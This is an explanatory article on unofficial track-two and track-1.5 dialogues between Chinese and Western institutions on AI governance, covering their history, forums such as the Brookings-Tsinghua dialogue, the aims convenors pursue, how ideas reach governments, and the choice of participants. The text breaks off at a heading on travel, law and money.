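# Track-two dialogue between Chinese and Western institutions on AI governance: forums, aims and results

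## What track-two dialogue is

Track-two dialogue is unofficial discussion between people from countries whose governments are in conflict or find it hard to talk. The participants are academics, retired officials and officers, company staff and policy researchers. They cannot commit their governments to anything, but they hope that what they learn or draft will reach people who can. Such talks have dealt with nuclear disarmament, civil wars and climate change, and American and Chinese institutions have held them on artificial intelligence since 2019.

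The track labels depend on who takes part. Track one means official talks between governments. Track two means talks between non-officials who hope to inform or influence policy. Track 1.5 means talks between serving officials and non-officials, with the officials usually attending in a personal capacity so that nothing they say counts as their government's position. The US Institute of Peace, which has run track 1.5 talks in Beijing, uses the same distinctions. Its specialists think the unofficial tracks work best when they have some connection to the formal policy process. This connection is usually called transfer, meaning the movement of ideas, wording or contacts from an unofficial dialogue into government decisions, for instance through a confidential briefing or a memo.

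An example from outside AI shows how track-two dialogue can feed into official talks. Direct talks between the American and Chinese militaries stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran was the top China official on the US National Security Council at the time. She told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that her side floated ideas in track-two dialogues about the level and topics of resumed military talks, then negotiated them through formal channels. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart the talks. Beran has a stake in track-two dialogue, as the incoming president of a committee that runs several.

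### Where the term came from

Track-two dialogue took place before it had that name, and *Track Two Diplomacy* (Fraser, 2012) describes several early cases. The oldest is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 to discuss how to avoid nuclear war. The Dartmouth Conferences between American and Soviet citizens followed in 1960. A few years later John Burton, a former Australian diplomat, brought together parties to a dispute between Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. His design became the classic workshop, in which a neutral facilitator helps a small group with access to decision-makers discuss the causes of the dispute instead of official positions.

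The term "track two" dates from *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), an article in the magazine *Foreign Policy* about what Americans and Russians could constructively discuss. Much of it concerned the psychology of violent conflict. If official diplomacy was track one, unofficial attempts to settle differences could be track two. Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, quotes the article's definition in *Track Two Diplomacy*, a 2006 retrospective. That definition began with "unofficial, non-structured interaction" and described such contact as open-minded and "strategically optimistic". His own 1987 definition was more cautious. He wrote that track two was no substitute for official relations, but that it helped leaders by exploring solutions out of public view, without formal bargaining, and by preparing public opinion so that leaders could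 take risks for peace.

Most textbooks instead quote a definition of track two as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations". Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, attributes it to Montville in 1981. Fraser attributes the same words to a 1991 text by Montville, and they do not match what Montville quotes from the 1981 article, so the definition may have appeared ten years after the term.

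Jones also regrets the word "diplomacy". People who take part in track two are not diplomats and represent nobody, and officials have long disliked private citizens who act like diplomats. The US Congress passed the Logan Act in 1799 after a Dr Logan travelled to Paris on his own to discuss relations with the French government. Under the act, citizens can be fined or imprisoned for corresponding with a foreign government, without authority, to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. "Dialogue" is a safer word and, for AI, a more accurate one. Burton and Montville had in mind peoples with a history of conflict, whereas Americans and Chinese who meet over AI are mostly worried about accidents and misuse that have not happened yet. In this they are closer to the Pugwash scientists.

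### Hard cases

Jones thinks it is probably impossible to define track two in a way that covers every case. The three labels fit US-China talks about AI reasonably well, but some participants and meetings are hard to classify.

Researchers from Chinese institutes with state ties can be hard to classify as unofficial participants. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections on average than their American counterparts. Their example was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receives money from the central government and the city of Beijing and also develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of its time. They said it arguably had no American equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association raises the same difficulty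 because its members include agencies with direct government ties. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers call it China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

Fraser, drawing on earlier work by Jones, says track 1.5 also covers non-officials who take part under something approaching "instructions" from their governments. This test is better than classifying people by employer, which would leave hardly any Chinese delegation in track two and make the term useless for China. Under Fraser's test, a Beijing academician who gives a personal view is in a track-two meeting, but one who presents a position approved by a ministry is in a track 1.5 meeting. Outsiders cannot see instructions, and often the other participants cannot either, so it is sensible to count such a person as a non-official unless there is evidence of instructions,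 and to bear the state tie in mind when interpreting what he or she says. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs, and the conferences accommodated this.

Under USIP's definition, a meeting is track 1.5 if a serving official attends "in a personal capacity". Jones uses a looser definition that includes such officials in track two, so two writers may label the same meeting differently. The stricter usage is more helpful because an official's presence changes what everyone else is willing to say and shortens the route into government. When USIP took a delegation to Beijing in 2013 for talks on avoiding crises, the group included a former national security adviser as well as Pentagon and State Department staff, so USIP (2013) called the talks track 1.5. "Personal capacity" is a convention that lets the official's government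 disown the conversation afterwards, even though everybody knows where the official works.

The convention that officials speak in a personal capacity is not always convincing. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, covered a meeting of about 40 people in August 2026, with AI on the agenda. The Chinese host was the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, whose head, Liu Haixing, gave an address based on the direction that the two heads of state had set. Feng lists participants from Chinese government departments and local governments, but on the American side only "figures from US strategic and business circles". The meeting mixed officials and non-officials, so track 1.5 is the right label. But it is hard to hear Liu's speech as a personal opinion, and the officials seem to have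 come mainly from China.

A company executive holds no government office and so belongs in track two, though some theorists disagree. Louise Diamond and John McDonald, whose 1991 scheme Fraser summarises, split diplomacy into nine tracks and gave business its own, the third. Their distinction has some merit, at least for AI, because the head of a laboratory can order a safety test that a professor can only recommend. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) recounts that China stayed out of the governments' joint statement at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, yet the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges. It also describes how firms shape national policy through seats on standards bodies, testimony at hearings, and staff who move between industry and government. Executives are therefore unusually able to act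 on what a dialogue recommends, but they are still non-officials and don't need a separate track.

The last case is a public conference that a vice-minister opens. The opening speech is a government statement to an audience, with no exchange. Shanghai's World AI Conference is an extreme example, since Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2025 and President Xi attended in 2026. Both it and the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum are multi-stakeholder forums, which mix academics, companies, officials and international bodies. Neither forum as a whole is track two, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the Shanghai conference as a hub for workshops, policy dialogues and side events. Some of those may well be track two or track 1.5, and the only way to tell is to check who attended each one.

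### Speaking without attribution

Unofficial talks depend on people saying things that would embarrass them if reported in the press. The most common protection is the Chatham House Rule, which Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London, adopted in 1927 and lets any group use. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant.

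Suppose a Chinese engineer says in a closed meeting that a certain safety test would be feasible in Beijing. Under the Chatham House Rule, an American participant may tell the State Department that someone at the meeting thought the test feasible, but may not name the engineer or the engineer's laboratory. The Rule does not mention nationality, but in a small bilateral meeting even "one of the Chinese engineers" can identify the speaker, so a careful participant leaves that out too. Sharing a list of attendees also requires prior agreement, because the Rule covers participants who did not speak.

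Organisers can make a dialogue more secret or more open than the Chatham House Rule does. Chatham House holds some events fully off the record when the Rule doesn't provide enough confidentiality. Convenors are the institutions that organise a dialogue, choose its participants and usually find the money. Guest and colleagues suggest that convenors should consider keeping the guest list secret, since some people will only come on that condition. Guest and colleagues admit that secrecy makes a dialogue less credible to outsiders, and suggest announcing a few names as a compromise. They also suggest publishing a summary of the discussion, so that experts in each country know that experts in the other are worried too.

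Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, joined several track-two discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told NPR that people speak more candidly there and feel no need to reach a public consensus. David Edelman, a former US official, takes part in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. He said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. The rule that lets participants repeat ideas without naming who raised them also makes it hard to trace a dialogue's influence.

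### Why AI came to be discussed this way

For years, China and Western countries had only unofficial channels for discussing AI. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019, more than four years before the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Britain and China started a formal dialogue in 2025, when progress between Beijing and Washington may have stalled, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). Official contact has since picked up. By November 2026, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) was discussing a formal bilateral dialogue and an incident channel, an agreed line through which the two governments warn each other of serious AI incidents. The shortage of official channels explains why the unofficial dialogues began, but it explains less well why they are still busy.

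Governments turn to outsiders partly because they lack the knowledge themselves. Unlike nuclear weapons, Edelman said, AI is a private-sector invention, made with a lot of help from academia, and no state has a monopoly on it. He said officials do not have time to sit through a hundred hours of dialogue or write fifty-page studies of every question, and hope that outsiders will. Responsibility within governments is also unclear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reviews the American agencies with some stake in frontier AI, from the Commerce Department to the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, let alone for talking with China about them. China has a similar problem with a different structure.

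The private sector's knowledge of AI is a good reason to hold track-two talks, but few people from industry took part, at least early on. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complained that most participants in recent track-two dialogues on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few from industry or with technical expertise. They feared that such a group would see AI only as a matter of geopolitics.

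Track-two dialogue also drew on personal ties among AI governance researchers, who were a small community before heads of state took up the subject. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, traces former staff and affiliates of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI to Google DeepMind, the Carnegie Endowment, the UK's AI Security Institute and Georgetown University. One affiliate, Brian Tse, founded Concordia AI in Beijing. Another, Fynn Heide, co-wrote the 2023 guide for organisers and co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which convenes scientists from China and the West. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, a podcast from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, the host introduced Tse as someone he had known for many years from forums in China and elsewhere. Li argues, plausibly, that such ties would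 outlast the closure of any single channel. But in a network this small, several dialogues may draw on the same few dozen people, and agreement among them is weaker evidence of agreement between two countries than the number of meetings would suggest.

### The institutions and their forums

University institutes convene much of the dialogue in China, while American hosts of dialogues on AI are more often think tanks. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is Brookings' partner, and Fudan University in Shanghai received researchers from the Safe AI Forum in March 2026 to compare rules for frontier AI. Besides Brookings, American hosts include the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whose broad economic dialogue with China covers AI. American universities have also convened track-two talks on other subjects. Susan Shirk of the University of California, San Diego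 founded a series on Northeast Asian security that has included Chinese participants since 1993.

Foreign-affairs bodies close to the state are characteristic of China, and the party's International Department is the clearest example. The closest American equivalents are private organisations run by former diplomats, like Beran's National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. These hosts offer access to decision-makers, but their guests have to work out how much of what they hear is policy.

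Safety non-profits have joined more recently. The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists have produced consensus statements that participants from both sides sign or endorse. Concordia AI, which is legally a social enterprise, works with Western researchers and was also an official governance adviser to the Shanghai conference in 2025. Laboratories mostly contribute participants and signatures, although the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host one of the scientists' meetings. UN agencies provide a neutral venue. In 2026 Edelman and his Tsinghua counterpart, Xiao Qian, presented their dialogue together at a Geneva conference of the UN's disarmament research institute, to an audience from countries affected by US and Chinese decisions.

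There are few main recurring forums with known dates. The entries for the first two are based on Li's count, and those for the track 1.5 series on Feng's report. The latest date for the Shanghai safety forum comes from Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

| Forum | Start | Convenors | Format | Latest known meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security | 2019 | Brookings Institution; Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Closed | Twelfth round, by 2026 |
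| International Dialogues on AI Safety | 2023 | Safe AI Forum, with local co-hosts | Scientific statement | Fifth session, London |
| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue (AI is one topic among several) | 2023 | Communist Party's International Department; Asia Society | Closed, with a press summary | 25 August 2026, Beijing |
| AI safety forum at the World AI Conference | 2024 | Concordia AI | Public | July 2026, Shanghai |

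## Setting the aim of a dialogue

Convenors often say they want to build trust or find common ground, but such aims leave nobody able to tell whether a meeting worked. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, written for a charity that has funded several US-China dialogues, calls such claims "extremely fuzzy" about how a conversation changes what a state does. In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) studied 79 unofficial Israeli-Palestinian projects from 1992 to 2004 and found that most of the organisers they interviewed also had only vague notions of how influential participants would bring about change at home.

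A convenor of talks on AI can choose from at least six aims: to correct misreadings of the other side, agree on terms, test proposals before governments commit, produce technical consensus, maintain contact when official talks stop, or raise the host's standing. Most dialogues pursue several at once, but the aims are worth separating because they affect policy in different ways and each has its own measure of success.

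### Six aims and their routes to policy

Correcting a misreading depends on the officials who assess threats. A participant who hears something that does not fit the official view of the other side tells these officials, who check it against other sources and may revise their view. Something like this seems to have happened in 2020, when parts of the Chinese military believed that an American attack in the South China Sea was imminent. A former US policymaker who worked at the Pentagon at the time told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials conveyed their fears through track-two and track 1.5 talks. The message reached the Pentagon's leaders, who telephoned their counterparts to say that no attack was coming. The call was a visible sign of success, although the account of what prompted it comes from one unnamed person. Signs of success are usually less obvious, such as officials no longer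 repeating a claim about the other side.

None of this requires the participants to like each other. Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, points out that France began cooperating with Germany after the Second World War because it saw an interest in doing so, and warmer feelings came decades later. Contact can also make opinions worse. One Israeli told Kaye that meeting a Syrian had convinced him the gaps between the two sides were unbridgeable. If he was right, that meeting also corrected a misreading.

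Agreeing on terms takes longer. Experts write down what each side means by a word, use the definition in their own briefings and hope that officials adopt it. Founders Pledge credits the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with a common understanding of terms like "autonomy", but says only that this may influence the official talks. A sign of success would be both governments using a word in the same sense in their own documents. A published glossary shows only that the experts agreed, because officials may not read it.

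Officials can test a proposal they don't yet want to be associated with by asking track-two participants to suggest it. If the other side reacts well, diplomats raise it formally, and if it reacts badly, nobody has lost face. Beran's account of how the military talks resumed in 2023 follows this pattern. Outsiders can see that a test succeeded when the proposal appears on an official agenda, but they will undercount successes because a test that ends in rejection is also successful and leaves no public record.

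Testing each side's expectations beforehand could have helped the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, called the episode "shambolic" in Brookings' July 2026 podcast. In an article in *AI* on what the two countries should discuss, Sun and Zhang (2024) proposed holding track-two talks before each official round, to find a preliminary consensus or at least establish where the sides differ, and again afterward to review what the officials had discussed. This is sensible, but an unofficial channel only aligns the two governments' expectations if somebody uses it for that purpose. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue was already running when the Geneva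 talks went wrong.

Technical consensus is the aim with the best-known success. In negotiations for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the two sides needed a way to tell earthquakes from secret nuclear tests, and Soviet participants disliked the American proposal for on-site inspectors. Scientists at Pugwash suggested "black box" seismic detectors instead. As Founders Pledge recounts, both President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission credited Pugwash with a breakthrough, although the negotiators never used the boxes. For AI, Xu and Sun propose that scientists work on safety benchmarks and testing protocols.

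A dialogue has most clearly succeeded when a method or phrase from the experts' text reappears in an official one, though the black boxes would have failed that test. Agreeing on recommendations is an earlier step. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing on the digital economy, including AI and semiconductors. It shows that former officials and experts from both countries could agree on a text, and gives them something to take to their governments.

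Maintaining contact became an important aim after Geneva, because the two governments held no further formal dialogue on AI for two years. Unofficial meetings continued. Tencent News (2025) describes one held by video in February 2025, soon after the change of administration in Washington. The participants included a former Chinese ambassador to the United States. The hope is that such people will bring knowledge and contacts back into government when political conditions allow.

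I.K. Gujral took part in an unofficial India-Bangladesh dialogue before becoming India's foreign minister and then prime minister, and a Bangladeshi participant became finance minister. Kaye reports that their moves into office helped settle a dispute over the Ganges and led to a treaty. The sign of success is therefore that people or papers from the unofficial talks appear in the official ones when those resume. A long run of meetings does not prove success, and the meetings may be interrupted when they are needed most. Fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 disrupted their unofficial dialogues as well.

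Hosts seldom say that they want to raise their own standing. A meeting with senior guests attracts funders and more senior guests, and eventually officials begin to consult the host's staff. The signs that this is working are the rank of the guests and invitations to advise. The aim is not always selfish, since Founders Pledge treats "convening power" as a reason to fund an organiser. But a host can gain a great deal of standing even if no idea from its meetings reaches a ministry.

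### How ideas leave the room

Much of the theory of transfer comes from work on violent conflicts, above all the one between Israelis and Palestinians. In the 1980s, Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist, began bringing together people close to Israeli and Palestinian leaders. Jones cites Kelman's view that unofficial talks can prepare for official ones by training people who may later negotiate, supplying specific ideas, and helping create a political climate in which negotiation is possible.

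*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar, 2023), an evidence review for USIP, distinguishes outcome-focused dialogues, which draft proposals for official use, from relationship-focused ones, which build trust and understanding. In a survey of more than 100 USIP-funded dialogue projects, over half were relationship-focused and a little over 30 per cent were outcome-focused. Testing proposals and producing technical consensus are outcome-focused aims, while maintaining contact is mostly relationship-focused. The distinction matters because participants can pass a draft to officials much more easily than they can pass on a relationship.

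Kaye describes transfer in three stages. In the first, socialisation, participants learn new concepts and come to see some value in cooperation. They then "filter" the concepts, adapting them to their own surroundings, and finally the ideas pass into policy. Filtering is easy to overlook. When Canada and Australia proposed a security conference for Asia on the European model, governments in the region found it too Western and set up the ASEAN Regional Forum instead. A proposal from London or San Francisco for testing frontier AI may likewise need a Chinese version, with Chinese authors, before a ministry in Beijing can adopt it.

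The last stage also needs what Kaye calls a "mentor", an official with the power to turn the idea into policy and a political reason to do so. She found that few dialogues got this far. One possible case is a joint study by a Jordanian and an Israeli, which the Jordanian believed had influenced the security section of their countries' 1994 peace treaty. In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Kaye judged South Asian dialogues somewhat more effective than those in the Middle East, where stalled official talks had held back the unofficial ones.

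Dialogues differ in whom they aim to influence. Kotelis (2006), in a thesis on Greek-Turkish dialogues, contrasts a forum aimed mainly at officials with a journalists' conference aimed at the journalists themselves and public opinion. Çuhadar and Dayton found organisers using five methods to reach officials: sending them recommendations, choosing well-placed participants, involving foreign third parties, giving the group a standing advisory role, and lobbying. Organisers favoured choosing well-placed participants, but *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar 2009), an earlier study of four initiatives on water and Jerusalem, found that this was not enough. Participants also had to contact negotiators or join the official teams, and officials had to be open to outside ideas. One Israeli group lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, and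 the mediators tried out some of its ideas in the negotiations.

Çuhadar and Dayton met only a handful of organisers who had attempted sideways transfer, to other experts and other dialogues, and some said that competition for donors discouraged them. This is a bigger loss for AI than it was for water, because engineers can change how a laboratory tests its models without waiting for a treaty. Downward transfer, through the press or public campaigns, became more common among the Israeli-Palestinian projects after official talks collapsed and there was nobody to brief. A public statement by AI scientists can likewise put pressure on governments that private briefings have not persuaded.

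Practitioners hold firm opinions about which of these methods work, but Çuhadar and Dayton found that nobody had tested those opinions. The evidence also comes largely from conflicts over land and identity. It is reasonably useful for understanding how ideas reach officials, but less so for judging whether Chinese and American engineers need to reconcile before they can agree on a safety test.

### Close to power or free to think

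The people best placed to take ideas into government are often the least able to come up with new ones. CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021) reports that John Burton thought it useless to bring officials into his workshops because they would defend positions. Kaye saw officials who attended in an unofficial capacity repeat familiar lines for fear of censure at home. Independent thinkers listened well, but they had little influence and often believed in dialogue before they arrived. Nearly half of the organisers whom Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed worried about meeting the same "usual suspects".

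Dialogues usually compromise by inviting retired officials. The Ottawa Dialogue, a set of projects on South Asia that Jones directs, has some 70 participants. Many of them once held power, and their successors still listen to them. "We try to feed our ideas into the process quietly," he told the University of Ottawa. Founders Pledge describes a less formal compromise in talks with China, where delegates often read out the party line in the official session and speak more frankly afterwards, especially over drinks.

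How close a convenor needs to be to government depends on the dialogue's aim. Testing a proposal is pointless unless someone can report the reaction to an official who cares, and correcting a misreading also requires access to officials. A group writing definitions or a testing method can start further from government, as long as it finds a way to reach officials later.

### What participants say the talks are for

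American and Chinese participants in the AI dialogues describe overlapping purposes. David Edelman of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue said in Geneva that the talks rest on mutual interest without mutual trust, and aim to lower the risk of unintended conflict and give governments ideas. His Chinese counterpart argued in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), an article written for *Foreign Policy*, that dialogue cannot end strategic competition but can help to manage shared risks and build technical confidence. She was writing about the coming official talks, but her argument also fits the unofficial ones. The track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026 had broader purposes. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists political trust and trade alongside AI.

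In May 2026, Xiao also hosted the Center for International Security and Strategy's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) with three Chinese participants in track-two talks: Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, Yao Xu of Fudan University and Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute. A week earlier, China's foreign ministry had confirmed that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to an official dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The episode covered several of the aims above. The group discussed how dialogue can make policy more predictable amid competition, why shared terminology matters, and what first-hand experience companies can bring. They also spent more than six minutes on whether track-two dialogue is "merely talking".

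The podcast's introduction suggests that keeping channels open may in itself reduce risk. This is a reasonable argument for making contact the aim of a dialogue, but it also lets the organizers count every meeting as a success.

The funder Founders Pledge thinks the strongest case for track two is that it brings neglected dangers to the attention of officials in several countries at once, including China, where a foreign charity may be unable to pay for policy advocacy. It puts the usual cost at $100,000 to $300,000 a session. It acknowledges that a Chinese participant might see such a dialogue as an influence operation, and advises organisers to ask what the other side thinks of a problem instead of telling it what to do.

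### Talk in place of action

Critics have made this complaint about official talks too. A commentary on Geopolitechs dismissed the 2024 Geneva round as "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", since the two sides agreed on little except that AI brings opportunities and risks and needs global governance. The worry about track two is that meetings let everyone feel busy while companies build more powerful systems and governments put off decisions.

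Edelman replies that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake, and that outsiders save officials time. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy" and cites Tobias Böhmelt's study of conflict mediation, which found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial tracks accompanied it. Founders Pledge rightly treats the figure as weak evidence, because unofficial talks may be more common where a settlement is already likely.

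The reply works well for testing proposals and for technical consensus, since both should produce something an official can use. It works less well for keeping contact alive, where the intended result is another meeting. Hass says seven years of dialogue have taught him that progress comes in sudden gains after rounds that seem to achieve nothing. He may be right, but the convenor of a failing dialogue would say the same. A convenor can answer this objection by naming the expected sign of progress in advance and allowing several rounds for it to appear.

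### False reassurance

A dialogue can also leave people less worried than they should be. Participants may lie, or may sincerely describe a programme without knowing about its secret parts. Founders Pledge cites the Soviet biological weapons programme as a case where more contact between experts might have helped, because Soviet decision-makers wrongly believed that the United States was hiding a programme of its own. But the example also supports the sceptics, because the Soviet Union was expanding its programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. American scientists who asked their Soviet colleagues about it would presumably have heard a denial.

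The KGB and the East German Stasi also deliberately manipulated Western peace groups, funding them and placing agents in them. One Reagan administration official called people in Pugwash "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". One person told Founders Pledge that some current dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. A former American official in talks on AI and biological risks was relaxed about this and told DefenseScoop (2024) that the Americans wanted to impart information, which a report through Chinese intelligence would deliver faster.

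Founders Pledge recommends debriefing participants after each session, asking for evidence, and comparing claims across several dialogues. It also notes that some information does not depend on honesty, such as which scientists attend and whether their colleagues defer to them. These checks are useful, but they will catch a false claim about a chip supply chain more easily than one about software, which satellites cannot photograph. The objection is therefore strongest when the aim is to correct misreadings, and it also applies to any private channel that carries reassurance during a crisis. It is weaker when the aim is technical consensus, because experts elsewhere can check whether a proposed test works, though they can't tell from the text whether a laboratory will run it.

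### Serving the host's image

Suspicion of the host can ruin a dialogue even when the participants are serious. Kaye describes an Egyptian-sponsored group of Egyptians, Israelis and Jordanians that discussed nuclear weapons. Israeli officials believed that Egypt was using the group to "drive a wedge between Israeli academics and their government". By one account, they were so disturbed that Israel tried to persuade the United States to stop funding the group.

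The objection applies most directly to the aim of gaining standing, but it can also apply to technical consensus and agreed terms if outsiders read a joint text as the host's publicity. One answer is that hosts always want something, and a university or government that enjoys the attention will keep paying for rooms and flights. That answer is fair as long as the guests also get something they can use at home.

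Western convenors are open to the same suspicion. In South Asia, foreign money created "perceptions of external interference" even among participants committed to the talks. Kaye suggested encouraging regional sponsors and local funding, even if the contributions were only symbolic. For US-China dialogues, Founders Pledge would prefer money from neutral countries or a coalition of funders.

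## Choosing participants, topics and limits on sharing

A convenor has to decide whom to invite, what to put on the agenda and how much technical detail to allow. These decisions depend on each other. For example, a laboratory engineer could compare test methods in detail, but her employer may forbid it. A retired ambassador can talk freely but may not know how the tests work.

### Chinese institutes and the state

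Chinese participants in AI dialogues come mostly from public universities, state academies, ministry think tanks and companies. By law, a Communist Party committee leads every public university, alongside a president who runs it. A professor at Tsinghua or Fudan therefore answers indirectly to party officials. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is a state research body, and the China Institute of International Studies belongs to the foreign ministry. Companies are more independent, but Guest and colleagues thought the Chinese government probably had more political influence over its companies and universities than the American government had over its own.

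These ties can make it easier to carry ideas from a dialogue into Chinese practice. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank linked to the industry ministry, runs a safety benchmark for Chinese models, as Siddiqui and colleagues describe. A researcher there who hears of a better test at a dialogue can suggest it to colleagues without lobbying anyone. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted a model AI law, and Chinese technical standards list academics, company staff and officials as co-authors.

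Some participants advise their government directly. *MAD problem*, a press article from 2026, describes an event at the US Capitol in late April where Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, spoke of a "mutual interest" in AI safety. He and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. Americans in the audience could reasonably hope that Xue would tell officials in Beijing how they had responded.

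The same ties limit candour. Guest and colleagues expected them to restrict what Chinese participants could say and to affect how others interpreted it. But the restriction is uneven. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Tsinghua's Xiao Qian (2026) openly criticises her own government, writing that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for official talks on AI and has let the United States shape much of it. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. This may be good advice, but most of the restrictions in dispute are American, so the request suits Beijing, and readers cannot tell how far it is her own idea.

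Convenors can avoid some of these problems by keeping the agenda technical, since a Chinese computer scientist risks little by saying that a test is unreliable. Guest and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about US-China relations may still be able to work together on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

### Whom Western participants speak for

American and European participants can usually say what they like, but often nobody at home has agreed to what they say. A professor speaks only for herself, and an employee of an AI lab can speak for the lab only with its permission, and never for its competitors. A former official may know exactly how one administration thought but have no access to the next.

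American policy can also change faster than researchers can describe it. Siddiqui and colleagues based much of their account of US policy on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded before their study came out. They noticed that the new administration avoided the word "safety". According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), by November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was talking about a dialogue with China on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred term.

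Congress is also divided over talking to China about AI, and the news outlet Semafor found that senators' views did not split neatly by party. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details, while some of his colleagues thought a dialogue could backfire. A Western participant who explains this disagreement is more useful to a Chinese listener than one who presents a single American view.

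Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure participants understand the limits of each other's influence. Otherwise trust suffers when a participant's employer does the opposite of what the participant said in the meeting.

### Who is missing

In 2024 Xu and Sun complained that people from foreign policy and the military dominated track-two talks on AI. But serving officers and intelligence staff cannot join these talks without turning them into track 1.5, so retired officers have to stand in for them. Scientists' dialogues have a further reason to leave out military participants, since Guest and colleagues advise against discussing military uses of AI, a topic that encourages people to think that one side's gain is the other's loss.

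The advice makes for a calmer meeting, but it has a drawback. Xiao worries that an AI system could issue a false warning or accidentally cause a cyber incident that the other country mistakes for an attack. Military and intelligence staff would probably have only hours to judge what had happened, and they may never have heard the scientists' discussion.

Leading laboratories are also difficult to recruit. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, note that developers may not want employees to attend in case they reveal what the company has achieved internally. At the time, they also knew of fewer Chinese than American AI company leaders who had warned publicly of catastrophic risks. This has begun to change. Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, have both discussed artificial general intelligence in public and stressed safety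 evaluation.

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety researchers know the most about frontier AI but governments decide what to do about it. Official talks have the same problem. Before Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, American officials wanted a working group whose members had both technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. Instead, AI was one of several topics, including trade, at a meeting between Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). A track-two convenor can invite both experts and officials, though they may need someone to explain the jargon as well as translate the language.

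Smaller states seldom take part in the bilateral dialogues, and their priorities differ. Lingua Sinica, a site that tracks Chinese activity at international forums, describes a group that China and Zambia set up at the United Nations in December 2024. Representatives of more than 80 countries attended its first meeting, on building AI capacity in poorer countries. Zambia's representative hoped it would narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. A closed discussion of how to test frontier models does little to narrow that gap, although a serious AI accident could affect Zambians too.

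Guest and colleagues think that adding participants from third countries would help even a dialogue aimed mainly at the United States and China, because the meeting would look less like a contest between two sides. They also see a trade-off between inviting new people, which creates more relationships, and inviting the same people repeatedly, which creates stronger ones. For a dialogue on sensitive technical questions, stronger relationships seem more important, since a newcomer gives everyone a reason to be careful again.

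### Travel, law and money

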